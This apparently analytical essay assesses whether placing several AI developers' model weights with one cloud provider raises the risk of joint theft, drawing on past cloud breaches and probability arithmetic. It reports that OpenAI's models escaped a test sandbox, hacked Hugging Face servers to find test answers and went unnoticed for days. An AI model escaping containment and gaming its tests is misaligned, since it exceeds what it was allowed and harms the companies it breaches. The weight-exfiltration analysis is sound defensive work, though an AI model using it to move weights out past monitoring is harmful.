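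The usual argument for steep harm is about the technological lead. *AI Security Priorities* says that an adversary who steals weights could erase potentially years of advantage. If the thief gets only one developer's weights, the other developers may still be ahead, but stealing the weights of every leading model removes the whole lead.

The argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose three developers are nine, six and three months ahead of the thief's own best model. Stealing one model at random gains the thief an average of six months. Stealing two gains eight, because only the better one counts, and stealing all three gains nine, so each further theft adds less harm. If only the complete loss of the lead matters, the expected harm is proportional to the number of thefts, because one random theft has a one in three chance of taking the leader's model, two have a two in three chance, and three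 are certain to include it. A thief who can choose the target will take the leader's model first, so further thefts add even less harm.

A better argument for steep harm is that developers can replace one another, so, as with the pumps, it matters most that at least one model still works. Someone who has a model's weights can test attacks on it privately for as long as they like, then use the successful ones against the company that still sells it. A bank or government department that relied on the stolen model could switch to a competitor's after one theft, but after three it might have no comparable model to switch to.

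A theft from all three developers would also strain the people responding to it. The provider's investigators would have to help three large victims at once, and all three would want help from the same outside specialists and government agencies. Each developer might want to move its weights to another provider immediately, but few providers keep enough AI chips idle to host them.

Ordinary data breaches offer some evidence on how harm grows with the number of victims. Geer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by the security firms RiskRecon and Cyentia, in which the median breach of a single organisation cost $77,200 and the median breach involving several cost $999,500. The breaches involving several organisations thus cost 13 times as much at the median, and they had about eight further victims for each organisation where a breach began. Among the most expensive 5% of breaches, the ratio of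 costs was at least roughly 26 to one, if the study's thresholds of $16 million and $417 million are representative. Harm per victim therefore seems to rise with the number of victims, though only modestly at the median. But breaches that spread to many organisations may be more serious for other reasons, and hardly any of these incidents can have resembled the theft of a frontier model.

Harm from misuse probably grows little as more models are stolen, but total harm grows faster because the thefts also leave fewer replacements and strain the response. How much faster depends on how heavily people rely on these models and how quickly developers can replace a stolen model with a better one. Nobody has measured either well enough to say whether total harm rises by more or less than threefold.

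### A bigger target and a better defence

So far the example has mostly kept the breach chance fixed, but moving three developers to one provider could raise or lower it. With full reach and the flat losses above, the shared provider could have a breach chance of up to 4.9% a year, more than twice the 2% at each separate provider, and still be the better option. With full reach and the steep losses, its breach chance would have to be below about 0.7%, roughly a third of that at each separate provider.

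Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020), in *Efficient Cyber Risk*, built a mathematical model of this trade-off for financial platforms. A client decides how to divide its assets between platforms and what fees to pay. Each platform then chooses how much to spend on security, and a hacker who sees these choices decides how much effort to put into attacking each platform. If the security level is at least as high as the value the hacker could steal, the hacker does not attack. Otherwise, the chance of a successful theft is one minus the ratio of the security level to that value.

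If the prize triples and security stays the same, theft becomes more likely. With a security level of 1, the hacker has a 50% chance of success when the prize is 2 and an 83% chance when it is 6. But if three firms move to one platform and security triples along with the prize, the chance doesn't change. In this model, a shared provider is safer only if it has more protection than its tenants would have had separately, combined.

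Brolley and colleagues find that a single platform invests more in security than two competing platforms combined. In large markets, it is also less likely to lose its clients' assets. If a client has assets worth 10 units, platforms start with equal defences, and a successful attack takes everything on a platform, the formulas give a 40% chance of theft from a single platform and a 50% chance from each of two platforms holding half the assets. The expected theft is 4 units with one platform and 5 with two.

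Although the single platform is safer, the client is worse off with it, partly because it charges higher fees and partly because the model assumes that harm grows with the square of the amount stolen. On that assumption, the expected harm is 40 for the single platform and 25 for the pair.

The model is useful for predicting the direction of these effects, not their size. In its formulas, a client of a single platform that faces any risk of theft pays a fee larger than the whole transaction, which no real client would do. A developer also can't reduce its risk by splitting the value of its weights evenly between two providers, as the client does with its assets, because a complete copy is worth stealing wherever it is. The client's closest counterpart is a government that cares about the total harm from all thefts.

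Most of the evidence that large targets attract more attacks comes from ordinary malware. Geer and colleagues cite a model by Adam O'Donnell in which, if all operating systems were equally vulnerable, rational malware writers would ignore Apple's Macs until Macs had about a sixth of the market. Writing malware takes the same effort however many machines it infects, so the writer targets the most common system. DFRLab similarly argues that cloud providers appeal to hackers who want to compromise many organisations at once.

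A spy seeking frontier weights has a short list of targets and will pursue them wherever they are. Three of them at one provider would justify a more expensive operation, but perhaps not three times as expensive, because the second and third models add little if the first gives the thief most of what it wants. If harm rises little after the first theft, the case for sharing a provider is stronger both because a joint breach does little added damage and because the provider is a less tempting target than its number of tenants would suggest. The hyperscalers were also major targets before they held any frontier weights, because they serve many governments and large companies.

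There is some evidence that scale helps defenders. A large antivirus company sees more attacks, so it can recognise new ones sooner. Geer and colleagues report that smaller financial firms suffer larger direct losses from security incidents than bigger ones. DFRLab says that economies of scale let hyperscalers build more robust security features than many small customers could, although it notes that experts disagree about whether clouds are safer on average. Schneier argues that one system set up by experts is far more secure than two systems run by less expert staff.

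But large organisations are slower to fix known flaws. In data from 300 companies that Geer and colleagues cite, large firms took a median of 157 days longer than small ones to patch three quarters of the flaws that attackers weren't yet exploiting. All the firms patched faster once attackers were exploiting a flaw, but the large ones were still the slowest. The data covers large companies in general, and a hyperscaler, whose business is selling computing, may well do better.

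Geer and colleagues also show how a larger number of attacks can cancel out a better defence. A provider that stops 99.9% of attempts has only about a 1% chance of stopping all of 4,600 attempts. If that provider faces more than 287 attempts, a small firm that stops only 75% of attempts but faces just one is safer on its own. The calculation treats attempts as independent, which suits mass phishing better than a long operation by one skilled team. It also assumes that a small firm can go unnoticed, and no frontier developer can count on that.

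Much of the evidence for economies of scale compares a large provider with small firms that defend themselves. That evidence helps in deciding whether a developer should move from a hyperscaler to a new cloud company or to its own server room. It is much less useful for deciding whether three developers should all use Amazon or split up among Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because each of those companies is already large enough to have the money, the staff and the visibility into incoming attacks. If the three share one provider, the additional tenants probably add little to its security, while the potential reward for a thief grows at least somewhat.

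## Whether one provider breach could reach several developers' weights

A provider breach ends in joint theft only if five conditions hold, each depending on the ones before it:

1. Entry: an attacker gets into systems that the provider itself runs.
2. Crossing: that access extends from one tenant to others.
3. Usable weights: the attacker reaches weights in a form that will run on other machines.
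4. Exit: the files leave without anyone noticing in time to stop them.
5. Repetition: the attacker manages all of this against a second developer before the first one's discovery ends the operation.

The yearly breach chance in the earlier arithmetic is the chance of entry, and reach depends on crossing, usable weights and exit. In publicly known cases, intruders have achieved entry and crossing at large providers. The only evidence on usable weights and exit comes from thefts of email, business records and passwords.

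### Getting into the provider's own systems

The best-documented provider breach began in May 2023, when a hacking group started reading email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and describes it as China-based. The group could forge digital passes because it had a signing key, which Microsoft's login system uses to mark passes as genuine.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them altogether after a major outage linked to that process, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and outside experts. Microsoft investigated 46 theories about the intrusion, but nine months later it still didn't know how or when the group had got the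 key. In September 2023 it had said that the key probably came from a file left behind by a system crash. It soon realised it had found no such file containing the key, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024.

Storm-0558 had also been inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, looking for documents about how Microsoft manages Azure and checks users' identities. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a different group, which the US government attributes to Russian foreign intelligence, had got into its corporate email. That group also reached some source code and internal systems. State-backed intruders can evidently get into a hyperscaler, though its corporate network may still be well separated from the machines that hold weights.

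Microsoft's record may not be typical. The Board blamed Microsoft's inadequate security culture and found that other large cloud providers had controls Microsoft lacked, some of which could have blocked or detected this intrusion. Amazon and Google may therefore be harder to breach this way. Microsoft has since replaced its signing keys and fixed the flaw that made the stolen key so powerful.

The Oracle breach of 2025 is harder to assess because the company and the hacker gave different accounts. ThaiCERT's *Oracle Notifies Customers Following Data Breach Allegedly Involving Cloud Credentials* (2025) reported that the hacker claimed to have millions of records from Oracle Cloud, including encrypted credentials for more than 140,000 users. Oracle told customers that its main cloud was not breached and that a hacker had taken user names from "two obsolete servers", as quoted in The Record's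 *CISA warns of potential data breaches caused by legacy Oracle Cloud leak*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) called the scope and impact unconfirmed.

Even on Oracle's account, this was a provider breach, since Oracle ran the servers. It may have given no access to the machines where Oracle's large tenants, probably including OpenAI, keep their weights. CISA stressed an indirect danger. People reuse passwords, and programmers write them into scripts where they are hard to find, so credentials from an old server can give access to a newer one long afterwards.

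Both breaches involved something old that the provider had not yet removed. A new AI data centre that relies on the provider's older login systems may therefore be less secure than its age suggests.

The best-documented breach of a shared platform in 2026 was at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for many organisations. The intruders were OpenAI's models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) explains that they had escaped a restricted test environment and were looking for the answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). OpenAI called the result a "platform-level compromise".

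Hugging Face is much smaller than a hyperscaler, so its breach is weak evidence of how hard it would be to break into Amazon or Google. A second case from 2026 involves Cloud One, a US Air Force cloud platform. In November, *Air Force Cloud One Breach* (Paganini, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that hackers had broken into it, but the attackers, the scope of the breach and the stolen data were unknown. Neither case is a confirmed breach of a hyperscaler's own systems.

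Entry to the provider's systems is the only requirement for theft that its tenants share completely. An attacker who has broken in to steal one developer's weights doesn't have to break in again to steal another's.

### Many victims without a provider breach

In 2024, thieves stole data that about 165 organisations, including Ticketmaster and the lender LendingTree, had stored with Snowflake, a cloud data company. The security firm Mandiant found that the thieves had logged in with the customers' own passwords, so this was not a provider breach, despite the number of victims. Malicious software had collected the passwords from computers that didn't belong to Snowflake, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. Mandiant said the campaign involved no "particularly novel or sophisticated tool" (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

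The thieves had to obtain a separate password for each victim, so this was a long series of small breaches. If the same thing happened to three frontier developers, it would not be joint theft as defined here, because no single breach would have exposed them all.

The losses were still correlated, because the customers depended on the same login rules. Snowflake had let them sign in without a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. CyberScoop reported that the company was "developing a plan to require" one only after the thefts. A provider can therefore contribute to widespread theft by allowing weak settings, even if no one breaks into its own systems. This is less of a worry for frontier developers than for the average Snowflake customer, since any competent security team would insist on the second proof. Dividing developers among providers would not help much if each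 provider allowed the same weak logins.

News reports often blur the distinction between a breach of a cloud provider and a breach of its customers' accounts. In August 2026, a hacker offered to sell 3.6 million employee records from McDonald's, Vodafone and other large companies. *Fortune 500 Companies Hit in Azure Data Theft Campaign* (Arghire, 2026) described the records as coming from the companies' own Azure tenants, and *3.6M Azure Records Allegedly Stolen From Major Companies* (Abdullahi, 2026) noted that nobody had confirmed a breach. Even if the records are genuine, the thief could have obtained them without breaching Microsoft's own systems.

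The Hugging Face incident included a similar mix-up. According to early reports, OpenAI's models had broken into a second hosting company, Modal Labs. Forlini reports that Hugging Face then clarified that Modal's infrastructure was untouched. One of Modal's customers had left a service open to the internet, and the models had used it as a base.

### From one tenant to the others

Storm-0558's key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. But because of a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked digital passes, the key also worked for business and government mail. The Board wrote that the key and the flaw together gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

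The group used this access on 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, a tiny fraction of the accounts it could have opened. Microsoft believes the group chose its targets by weighing what it might learn against the risk of discovery. The number of known victims can therefore be much smaller than the number an intruder could have reached. The stolen key could also have opened some other applications that relied on Microsoft's login system, though Microsoft is confident the group used it only for mail.

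Two years later, a researcher found a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID that could have exposed more than mail. Entra ID checks the identities and permissions of Microsoft's business customers, including those on Azure. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema (2025) describes how he could use his test tenant to act as an administrator in any other tenant, except probably those in separate national clouds. An administrator could take control of anything the tenant kept on Azure. The flaw, CVE-2025-55241, received the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw*.

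Mollema tried the steps only in his own tenants. He reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, Microsoft fixed it three days later, and he published his account in September. Microsoft found no sign in its internal records that anyone had abused it. The flaw is evidence that crossing between tenants was possible on a very large scale, but it doesn't indicate how often intruders manage it.

The most worrying detail for frontier developers is that no tenant setting would have blocked the attack. Developers with excellent security and developers with poor security would both have been open to the same intruder. In a case like this, an intruder who can cross to one developer can almost certainly cross to the next. National clouds, which use their own signing keys, were probably an exception, and that is somewhat reassuring.

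Cloud Hopper, an espionage campaign that the security firm BAE Systems and the consultancy PwC exposed in April 2017, targeted managed service providers, companies that run other firms' computer systems. A US indictment accused a Chinese hacking group, APT10, of using these providers' networks from 2014 onwards to get into their clients' computers, according to CRN's *U.S. Justice Department Indicts Chinese Hackers For Targeting MSPs*. China denied supporting or directing the group, according to CCDCOE's *Operation Cloudhopper (2017)*.

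In a separate US case, intruders got into a Californian service provider around May 2017 and from there into at least 15 servers on as many as seven customers' networks, according to CRN's *MSP Cyberattacks Part Of US Accusations Against Chinese Group*. Three of those customers were service providers themselves, so the breach could have spread further. Access to one client didn't automatically give access to all of them, whereas with the Entra ID flaw it would have.

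A managed service provider logs in to its clients' machines as part of its job, while a hyperscaler that rents whole machines to a developer has much less reason to log in. The comparison with Cloud Hopper is much closer for copies of a model that the hyperscaler runs itself for resale.

An intruder may not have to cross from one tenant to another to reach these resale copies. Amazon runs both Claude and GPT-5.5 in its Bedrock catalogue, so someone who broke into the systems that run Bedrock would already have access on the provider's side. Whether one intrusion could reach both models would depend on how Amazon separates them within the service. Mollema also expected Microsoft's own tenant to be among the first compromised by an attacker using the Entra ID flaw, because Microsoft's consultants often have guest accounts with customers.

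### From access to usable weights

No intruder took a frontier model's weights in any of the public cases. The table lists what the intruders did take, what caused each incident, and how long it took someone to notice.

| Case | Cause | Customers affected | Time to detection | What was taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Stolen signing key and a flaw in Microsoft's checks | 22 organisations, 503 personal accounts | About a month after the first known access | Email |
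| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | Flaw that a researcher found; no known intrusion | None known; nearly all tenants were open to attack | Unknown how long the flaw existed | Nothing known |
| Cloud Hopper, exposed 2017 | Intruders used service providers' access to their clients | Total unknown; targets in 15 countries | Up to three years | Intellectual property and business data |
| Oracle, 2025 | Intrusion into old servers; method not public | Disputed | Unknown | User names and credentials; the rest is disputed |
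| Snowflake, 2024 | Customers' stolen passwords; no provider breach | About 165 organisations | About a month until Mandiant had identified several victims | Customers' stored data |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Intrusion by OpenAI's models | No loss of customer data found | Four and a half days at most | Internal datasets and credentials |

Cloud Hopper is the closest of these incidents to weight theft in its aim, because the intruders wanted companies' technical secrets. But stolen weights are harder to use than ordinary business documents, which can be read once copied. The weights may be encrypted, and the thief also needs the model's architecture and software that can run it.

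Encryption protects weights only if the intruder can't get the provider's systems to decrypt them. A storage service normally decrypts a file for anyone who appears to have permission to read it. An intruder with a forged identity, like Storm-0558's, would appear to have that permission, so the encryption would not stop them. A developer that controls its own keys outside the provider's ordinary login system would be better protected, at least for copies in storage.

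Intruders breached Hugging Face, a shared platform that stores models, and harvested credentials and moved through several of its internal clusters, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face later found that they had accessed five datasets of test solutions and that customer-facing models were unaffected, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Because the intruders wanted test answers, their failure to take models is weak evidence that the models were out of reach. Much of what Hugging Face hosts is also public anyway.

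Whether stolen weights are usable is also the condition most likely to differ between developers. One developer may hold its own encryption keys while another leaves them with the provider, so an intruder who gets both companies' files could read only the second company's. The difference would be smaller for copies the provider hosts for resale, because its software has to be able to load every model it serves. If the provider loads OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the same way, an intruder who learns to extract one can probably extract the other.

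### Getting terabytes out unnoticed

Storm-0558 downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone, which was a serious loss but probably not much data. Those emails would have had to average 26 megabytes each to match the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3. RAND has good reason to expect that a model's size makes copying it easier to monitor.

The size of the weights is less of an obstacle if the thief has time. The first known access to the mailboxes was on 15 May 2023, and the State Department noticed on 15 June. A thief with 31 days could copy out K3 at a steady 4.7 megabits per second, about the rate of a high-definition video stream. Three models of that size would need 14 megabits per second, which is very little traffic for a data centre.

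A developer that sells its models through several clouds routinely has to transfer complete copies of the weights. A large transfer to an unfamiliar address should raise an alarm, but one that looks like the delivery of a new model to another region might not. How well the alarm works depends on whether someone has listed the approved destinations in advance and whether the intruder can change that list.

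Past breaches have been poorly detected. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered Storm-0558, because it had paid for extra logs of who opened which mailbox and had written its own rule to flag odd patterns in them. The Board found that few, if any, of the other victims had bought those logs. When the Commerce Department learned that it was also a victim, Microsoft could turn on the extra logging but couldn't supply those logs for the period of the intrusion. Detection was worse in Cloud Hopper, which was exposed in 2017 but had been under way since 2016, and possibly since 2014, according to Dark Reading's *Chinese APT10 Hacking Group Suspected of Global Campaign Targeting MSPs*.

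Frontier developers have more money for monitoring than most of these victims, but that doesn't guarantee they watch their systems closely. In July 2026, OpenAI's models spent more than four days breaking into other companies' systems. OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, according to a Reuters report that Forlini cites. The models got out of a test environment that was supposed to have no general internet access, and a developer should notice unexpected traffic from such an environment.

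Hugging Face did better, detecting the intrusion within days with the help of AI. But according to noze, several security tools raised alerts during the attack that nobody connected. The attack was most active on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Some logging is also hard for an intruder to avoid. With the Entra ID flaw, reading a tenant's directory left no trace in the tenant, but changing anything usually did. An intruder who wanted weights would probably have had to change permissions to reach them. However, the log entry would have looked like a legitimate administrator's work to a tenant who didn't know what to look for.

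Whether stealing one developer's weights makes it easier to steal another's depends on who monitors outgoing traffic. Two developers that rent machines can each monitor what leaves their own, and one may catch what the other misses. When the copies are for resale and run on machines the provider operates, the provider may be the only one able to see the traffic. If it misses one theft, it will probably miss a second that looks the same.

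### Robbing a second developer before the alarm

Sharing a provider has one advantage for customers, since one that notices an intrusion can end it for all of them. Each additional victim gives an intruder more to steal but also adds a security team that might notice. The State Department's call on 16 June 2023 led Microsoft to disable the key Storm-0558 had stolen, which apparently shut the group out of every victim's mail, although Microsoft had not yet identified all the other victims. If Storm-0558 had not targeted the State Department, it might have gone on reading the others' mail for much longer.

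However, Microsoft did not disable the key until 24 June, nine days after the State Department first noticed something odd. It had notified the Commerce Department the day before. The State Department later told the FBI that the intruders had been in its mailboxes until 20 June, several days after it spotted them. A thief with a fast connection can copy a model the size of K3 in less than half an hour, so a nine-day delay would leave plenty of time to copy a second model.

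Warnings don't always get through, either. Only Microsoft could identify most of Storm-0558's victims, and legal and contractual limits restricted what it could tell the government about them without their consent. Some of the people it notified mistook the messages for spam. A provider with three frontier developers as tenants could presumably telephone them, but it would first have to realize that the problem was in its own systems. Microsoft first assumed that the State Department intrusion came from stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to find out otherwise.

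In the Snowflake case, the victims had even less shared evidence to work from. CyberScoop dates the first known activity to 14 April 2024. Mandiant began investigating a batch of stolen data five days later, but identified several Snowflake customers as victims only on 14 May.

An intruder with access to two developers' weights could prepare quietly and copy both sets at the same time, so that neither theft would give warning of the other. AI makes this easier because a thief no longer needs a separate team of experts for each target. The models that broke into Hugging Face carried out about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, most of which failed. Hugging Face concluded that AI agents let an attacker try many more routes and replace failed ones much faster.

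Suppose, for illustration, that crossing, usable weights and exit each have a 50% chance of success after a breach. The thief then gets a given developer's weights one time in eight. If success against one developer were independent of success against another, the thief would get both sets one time in 64. If crossing and exit work for both developers or for neither, and only obtaining usable weights is independent, the thief gets both one time in 16. If all three work for both or for neither, the thief gets both one time in eight, so having to succeed against a second developer adds no protection.

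### Has anyone reported a joint theft?

No joint theft of several developers' weights is publicly known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed theft of any developer's weights up to December 2025, and the two earlier leaks that RAND mentions each involved a single model.

The 2026 headlines about AI models "escaping" describe models acting outside their tests, not an intruder stealing a copy of the weights. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, report that models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of internal tests and hacked companies. In the OpenAI case, the models gained internet access from a test environment and acted on other companies' systems.

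A joint theft could also have gone unreported. The Board noted that cloud providers don't always disclose flaws that they can fix without their customers' help. Oracle informed customers privately for weeks while avoiding public comment. A provider that had lost two developers' weights would have to tell those developers. But neither the provider nor the developers would have much commercial reason to tell anyone else, and a government that had stolen the weights would have no reason to.

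### The weakest condition and the least known

Joint theft is most likely to fail at exit, when the thief has to move the weights out. Only at this stage is a frontier model clearly harder to steal than the mail and records that intruders have taken before, because the developer knows which files matter, and those files are few and enormous. But the Storm-0558 and Cloud Hopper intrusions both lasted long enough for a patient thief to move several models, so this advantage helps the developer only if someone is monitoring the route by which the weights would leave.

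The least understood step is whether an intruder with wide access to a provider's systems could get frontier weights in a form that runs, because no known intrusion has tested it. There are publicly known cases of people breaking into a provider and crossing between customers, and past cases give a rough idea of how long intruders go unnoticed. Outsiders don't know who holds the encryption keys for each copy of the weights, or how far a provider separates the models that it serves itself. Those arrangements largely determine whether a thief who can take one developer's weights can also take another's.

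A well-resourced state could plausibly reach several developers' weights by breaching one cloud provider, though nobody has shown that this can be done. The risk is probably greatest for the copies that providers run themselves, because an intruder may have no tenant boundary to cross and developers are least able to monitor those copies.

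## Why using several clouds protects against outages but not theft

A developer that places copies of a model with several cloud providers can keep its service running when one of them fails. Claude stayed online during Amazon's major outage in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic strikes multibillion-dollar deal with Google to access a million TPUs* (2025). But each extra copy gives a thief another place to steal the model from.

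A service that runs on several clouds stops only if all of them fail at once. But a thief needs only one complete copy of the weights, and can steal it from any cloud that hosts them.

A hypothetical developer uses three providers whose failures are unrelated. Each provider has a 2% chance of being down at any given moment and a 2% chance of having the weights stolen from it in a given year. (Real clouds are down far less often.) By the same arithmetic as for three developers on separate providers, all three are down together 0.0008% of the time, while the yearly chance of a theft from at least one is 5.9%. Going from one provider to three therefore makes an outage 2,500 times less likely and a theft almost three times more likely.

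The developer could split the weights between providers instead of copying them. If each provider held a third of an encrypted file that was useless without the rest, a thief would have to steal from all three providers, but an outage at any of them would make the file unreadable. A technique called secret sharing allows a compromise in which any two of the three pieces are enough to recover the file. On the figures above, the chance of theft and the chance of being unable to read the file are then both 0.12%. This could work for a backup, but not for a model in use, because the chips running it need all the weights.

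### The outage of 3 September 2026

Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all failed within 90 minutes of each other on the morning of 3 September 2026. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business behind Grok, blamed its Memphis data centre for an outage of about three and a half hours. It apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them (Engadget, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic may well have been one of them, as it rents Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Claude's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30 (CircleID, *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*). But Anthropic mentioned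 only an "infrastructure issue" and did not say whether Memphis was involved.

OpenAI gave a different cause, a routing error that began around 14:43 UTC and that it fixed 34 minutes later, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft's Azure and the network company Cloudflare reported no major incidents at the time. Nobody has confirmed a common cause.

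ChatGPT could easily have gone down at the same time by coincidence. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* cites the companies' own uptime figures for the previous 90 days, 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai, which amount to roughly eight and 13 hours of downtime. If the two services failed independently, they would be down together for an average of 2.8 minutes every 90 days, so chance alone would produce one 34-minute overlap about every three years. The Grok and Claude outages are harder to attribute to chance, because the two services failed within minutes of each other and Anthropic rents its Memphis data centre from Grok's owner.

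The same uptime figures show that real services are far from following the every-host rule. If claude.ai had three independent hosts, each able to carry the whole service, each would have to be down about 18% of the time for the service to be down 0.6% of the time. No large cloud is that unreliable. Most of Claude's downtime must come from something else, such as faults in Anthropic's own software or a lack of spare machines. OpenAI's routing error was a software fault of this kind, and extra hosts don't help when the software that directs users to them breaks.

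Spare machines are expensive. If one of three hosts fails, the other two can take over its work only if all three leave a third of their chips idle in normal operation. *Can Anthropic Survive Without Google & AWS?*, by the analyst firm Aragon Research, described Anthropic as having to limit its service for lack of hardware, and a company in that position has no chips to leave idle. Extra copies of the weights therefore protect a service from outages only if the developer also pays for idle chips, but they expose the weights to theft either way.

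Customers who use several AI services as backups for each other also depend on those services not all failing at once. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching models does little good when several fail together. A business that kept Grok as its backup for Claude may have had both running in Memphis without knowing it.

If the trouble in Memphis had been an intruder copying files, Anthropic could have kept serving customers from its other hosts, but any weights stored in Memphis would still have been stolen.

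### Three developers and three providers

OpenAI and Anthropic have both placed models with all three hyperscalers, largely to reach those companies' customers. The table shows how overlapping hosting affects three imaginary developers. Each provider again has an independent 2% yearly chance of a breach, in which the thief gets everything the provider holds. In the third row, each provider holds the weights of two developers.

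| Arrangement | Any theft | Two or more developers robbed | All three robbed | Expected number robbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three developers with one provider | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.06 |
| Exclusive hosting, a different provider each | 5.9% | 0.12% | 0.0008% | 0.06 |
| Two of the three providers each | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.12% | 0.12 |
| All three developers with all three providers | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.18 |

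Exclusive hosting and full overlap have the same 5.9% chance of at least one theft, because a thief has three providers to try in both cases. But with full overlap, every theft takes all three developers' weights. Even with partial overlap, every theft takes two developers' weights if each provider holds two.

Full overlap is worse than either exclusive hosting or a single shared provider on any plausible view of how harm grows with the number of thefts. It leads to the same disaster as a single shared provider, but three times as often. On the earlier scale where further thefts add little harm, its expected harm is 7.1 units a year, against 5.9 for exclusive hosting and 2.4 for one shared provider. On the steep scale, its expected harm is 52.9 units a year, against 6.1 for exclusive hosting and 18 for one shared provider.

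Overlap also raises each developer's own risk from 2% to 5.9%, so developers have a selfish reason to care about it. They may still decide that the extra sales and reliability are worth the added risk.

These figures depend on some generous assumptions, the most important being that a breach exposes the weights of every developer using the provider. If a breach instead had an independent 50% chance of exposing each developer's weights, full overlap would give a 5.2% chance of some theft but only a 0.8% chance of theft from all three developers. If half of all breaches exposed every developer's weights and the other half exposed none, both chances would be 3%.

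The example also assumes that every host has equally valuable weights. Microsoft's machines can run Anthropic's Opus 5.5 but not the stronger Fable 5.2, so a thief there would probably miss Anthropic's best model. If a developer sold its older models through every provider but kept its newest with one, only the older models could be stolen from any of them. The developer would lose some sales, but this would be much less drastic than leaving two clouds altogether.

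### What the providers have in common

Breaches at different providers aren't fully independent, because the providers use some of the same hardware and software. For example, someone who found a serious flaw in the firmware of Nvidia's chips might be able to exploit it at Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceX. Flaws in widely used operating systems and server components could also affect several providers.

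Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, according to its *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*. A flaw confined to Nvidia's chips would therefore not affect the copies of the weights on TPUs and Trainium. This variety limits how much service a single flaw can interrupt, but it helps much less against theft, because a thief who can get the weights out of the Nvidia machines doesn't need the others.

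If a tenth of each provider's 2% risk comes from a problem in shared parts that hits all three at once, the chance that all three fail rises to about 0.2%, as in the earlier beta-factor example. The chance that at least one fails drops slightly, from 5.9% to 5.5%, because some failures that would have happened separately now happen together. Shared parts undo most of the protection against outages but barely change the risk of theft from a developer that uses all three providers.

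Shared parts also weaken the case for exclusive hosting, but it still holds. With the same shared tenth, the chance that all three developers have their weights stolen is 0.2% under exclusive hosting and 5.5% under full overlap, about 27 times as high.

One tenth may be too high for theft. A faulty update from a supplier can accidentally stop several clouds in one morning, but a thief who knows of a flaw in a chip that several providers use still has to get into each provider, find the weights and move them out. However, a patient thief could keep the flaw secret and use it at one provider after another.

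A developer can itself create a weakness that all its clouds share. If one engineer's account can send new models to every cloud, whoever steals that account may be able to reach every copy without breaching any provider. Using more providers does not protect against this.

### No safer than the weakest host

Oliver Habryka, who heads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic in November 2025, on the day Microsoft announced that it would sell Claude. He argued that a developer's weights can be no more secure than its compute providers. The any-host rule implies that the weights are less secure than even the weakest provider, because the risks at the other hosts add to the risk there. If two hosts each have a 2% risk of theft a year, the combined risk is 4%. Adding a third host with a 10% risk raises it to 13.6%.

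Habryka criticised Anthropic's safety policy, which promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams", among others. He reasoned that Claude was available in so many cloud regions that its weights must be in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft ordered a theft, he argued, a team could get physical access to the machines there and use it to extract the weights. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He didn't think such a theft was likely, and estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three companies would find an attempt worth the risk within a year.

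Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections everywhere it deployed its models, and that "cloud environments are no different". He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. He later pointed to a May 2025 change that excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the policy. A colleague agreed that Habryka's scenario was out of scope, and the two men then argued about whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders.

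The dispute over the wording matters less now because Anthropic has rewritten the policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the new version the most significant update yet.

The argument about joint theft assumes that someone who controls a provider's building can get usable weights out of it, which is disputed. Another participant in the discussion defended Amazon, pointing out that it designed its Nitro server system so that no employee can read a customer's data, and that the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking such protections. He added that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to withstand physical attack, which he took as a sign that data centres didn't yet meet that standard.

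The exchange doesn't settle the matter because nobody in it had inspected the machines that run Claude. Clinton's assurance is relevant because good controls can limit what a thief can reach, even at a badly defended provider. But under the any-host rule, those controls must work at every host, and the evidence about Nitro covers only Amazon. Habryka's scenario also involves a provider stealing from its own customer. An outside intruder usually lacks both an executive's help and access to the building, so his argument applies more strongly to untrustworthy hosts than to hosts that someone else has breached.

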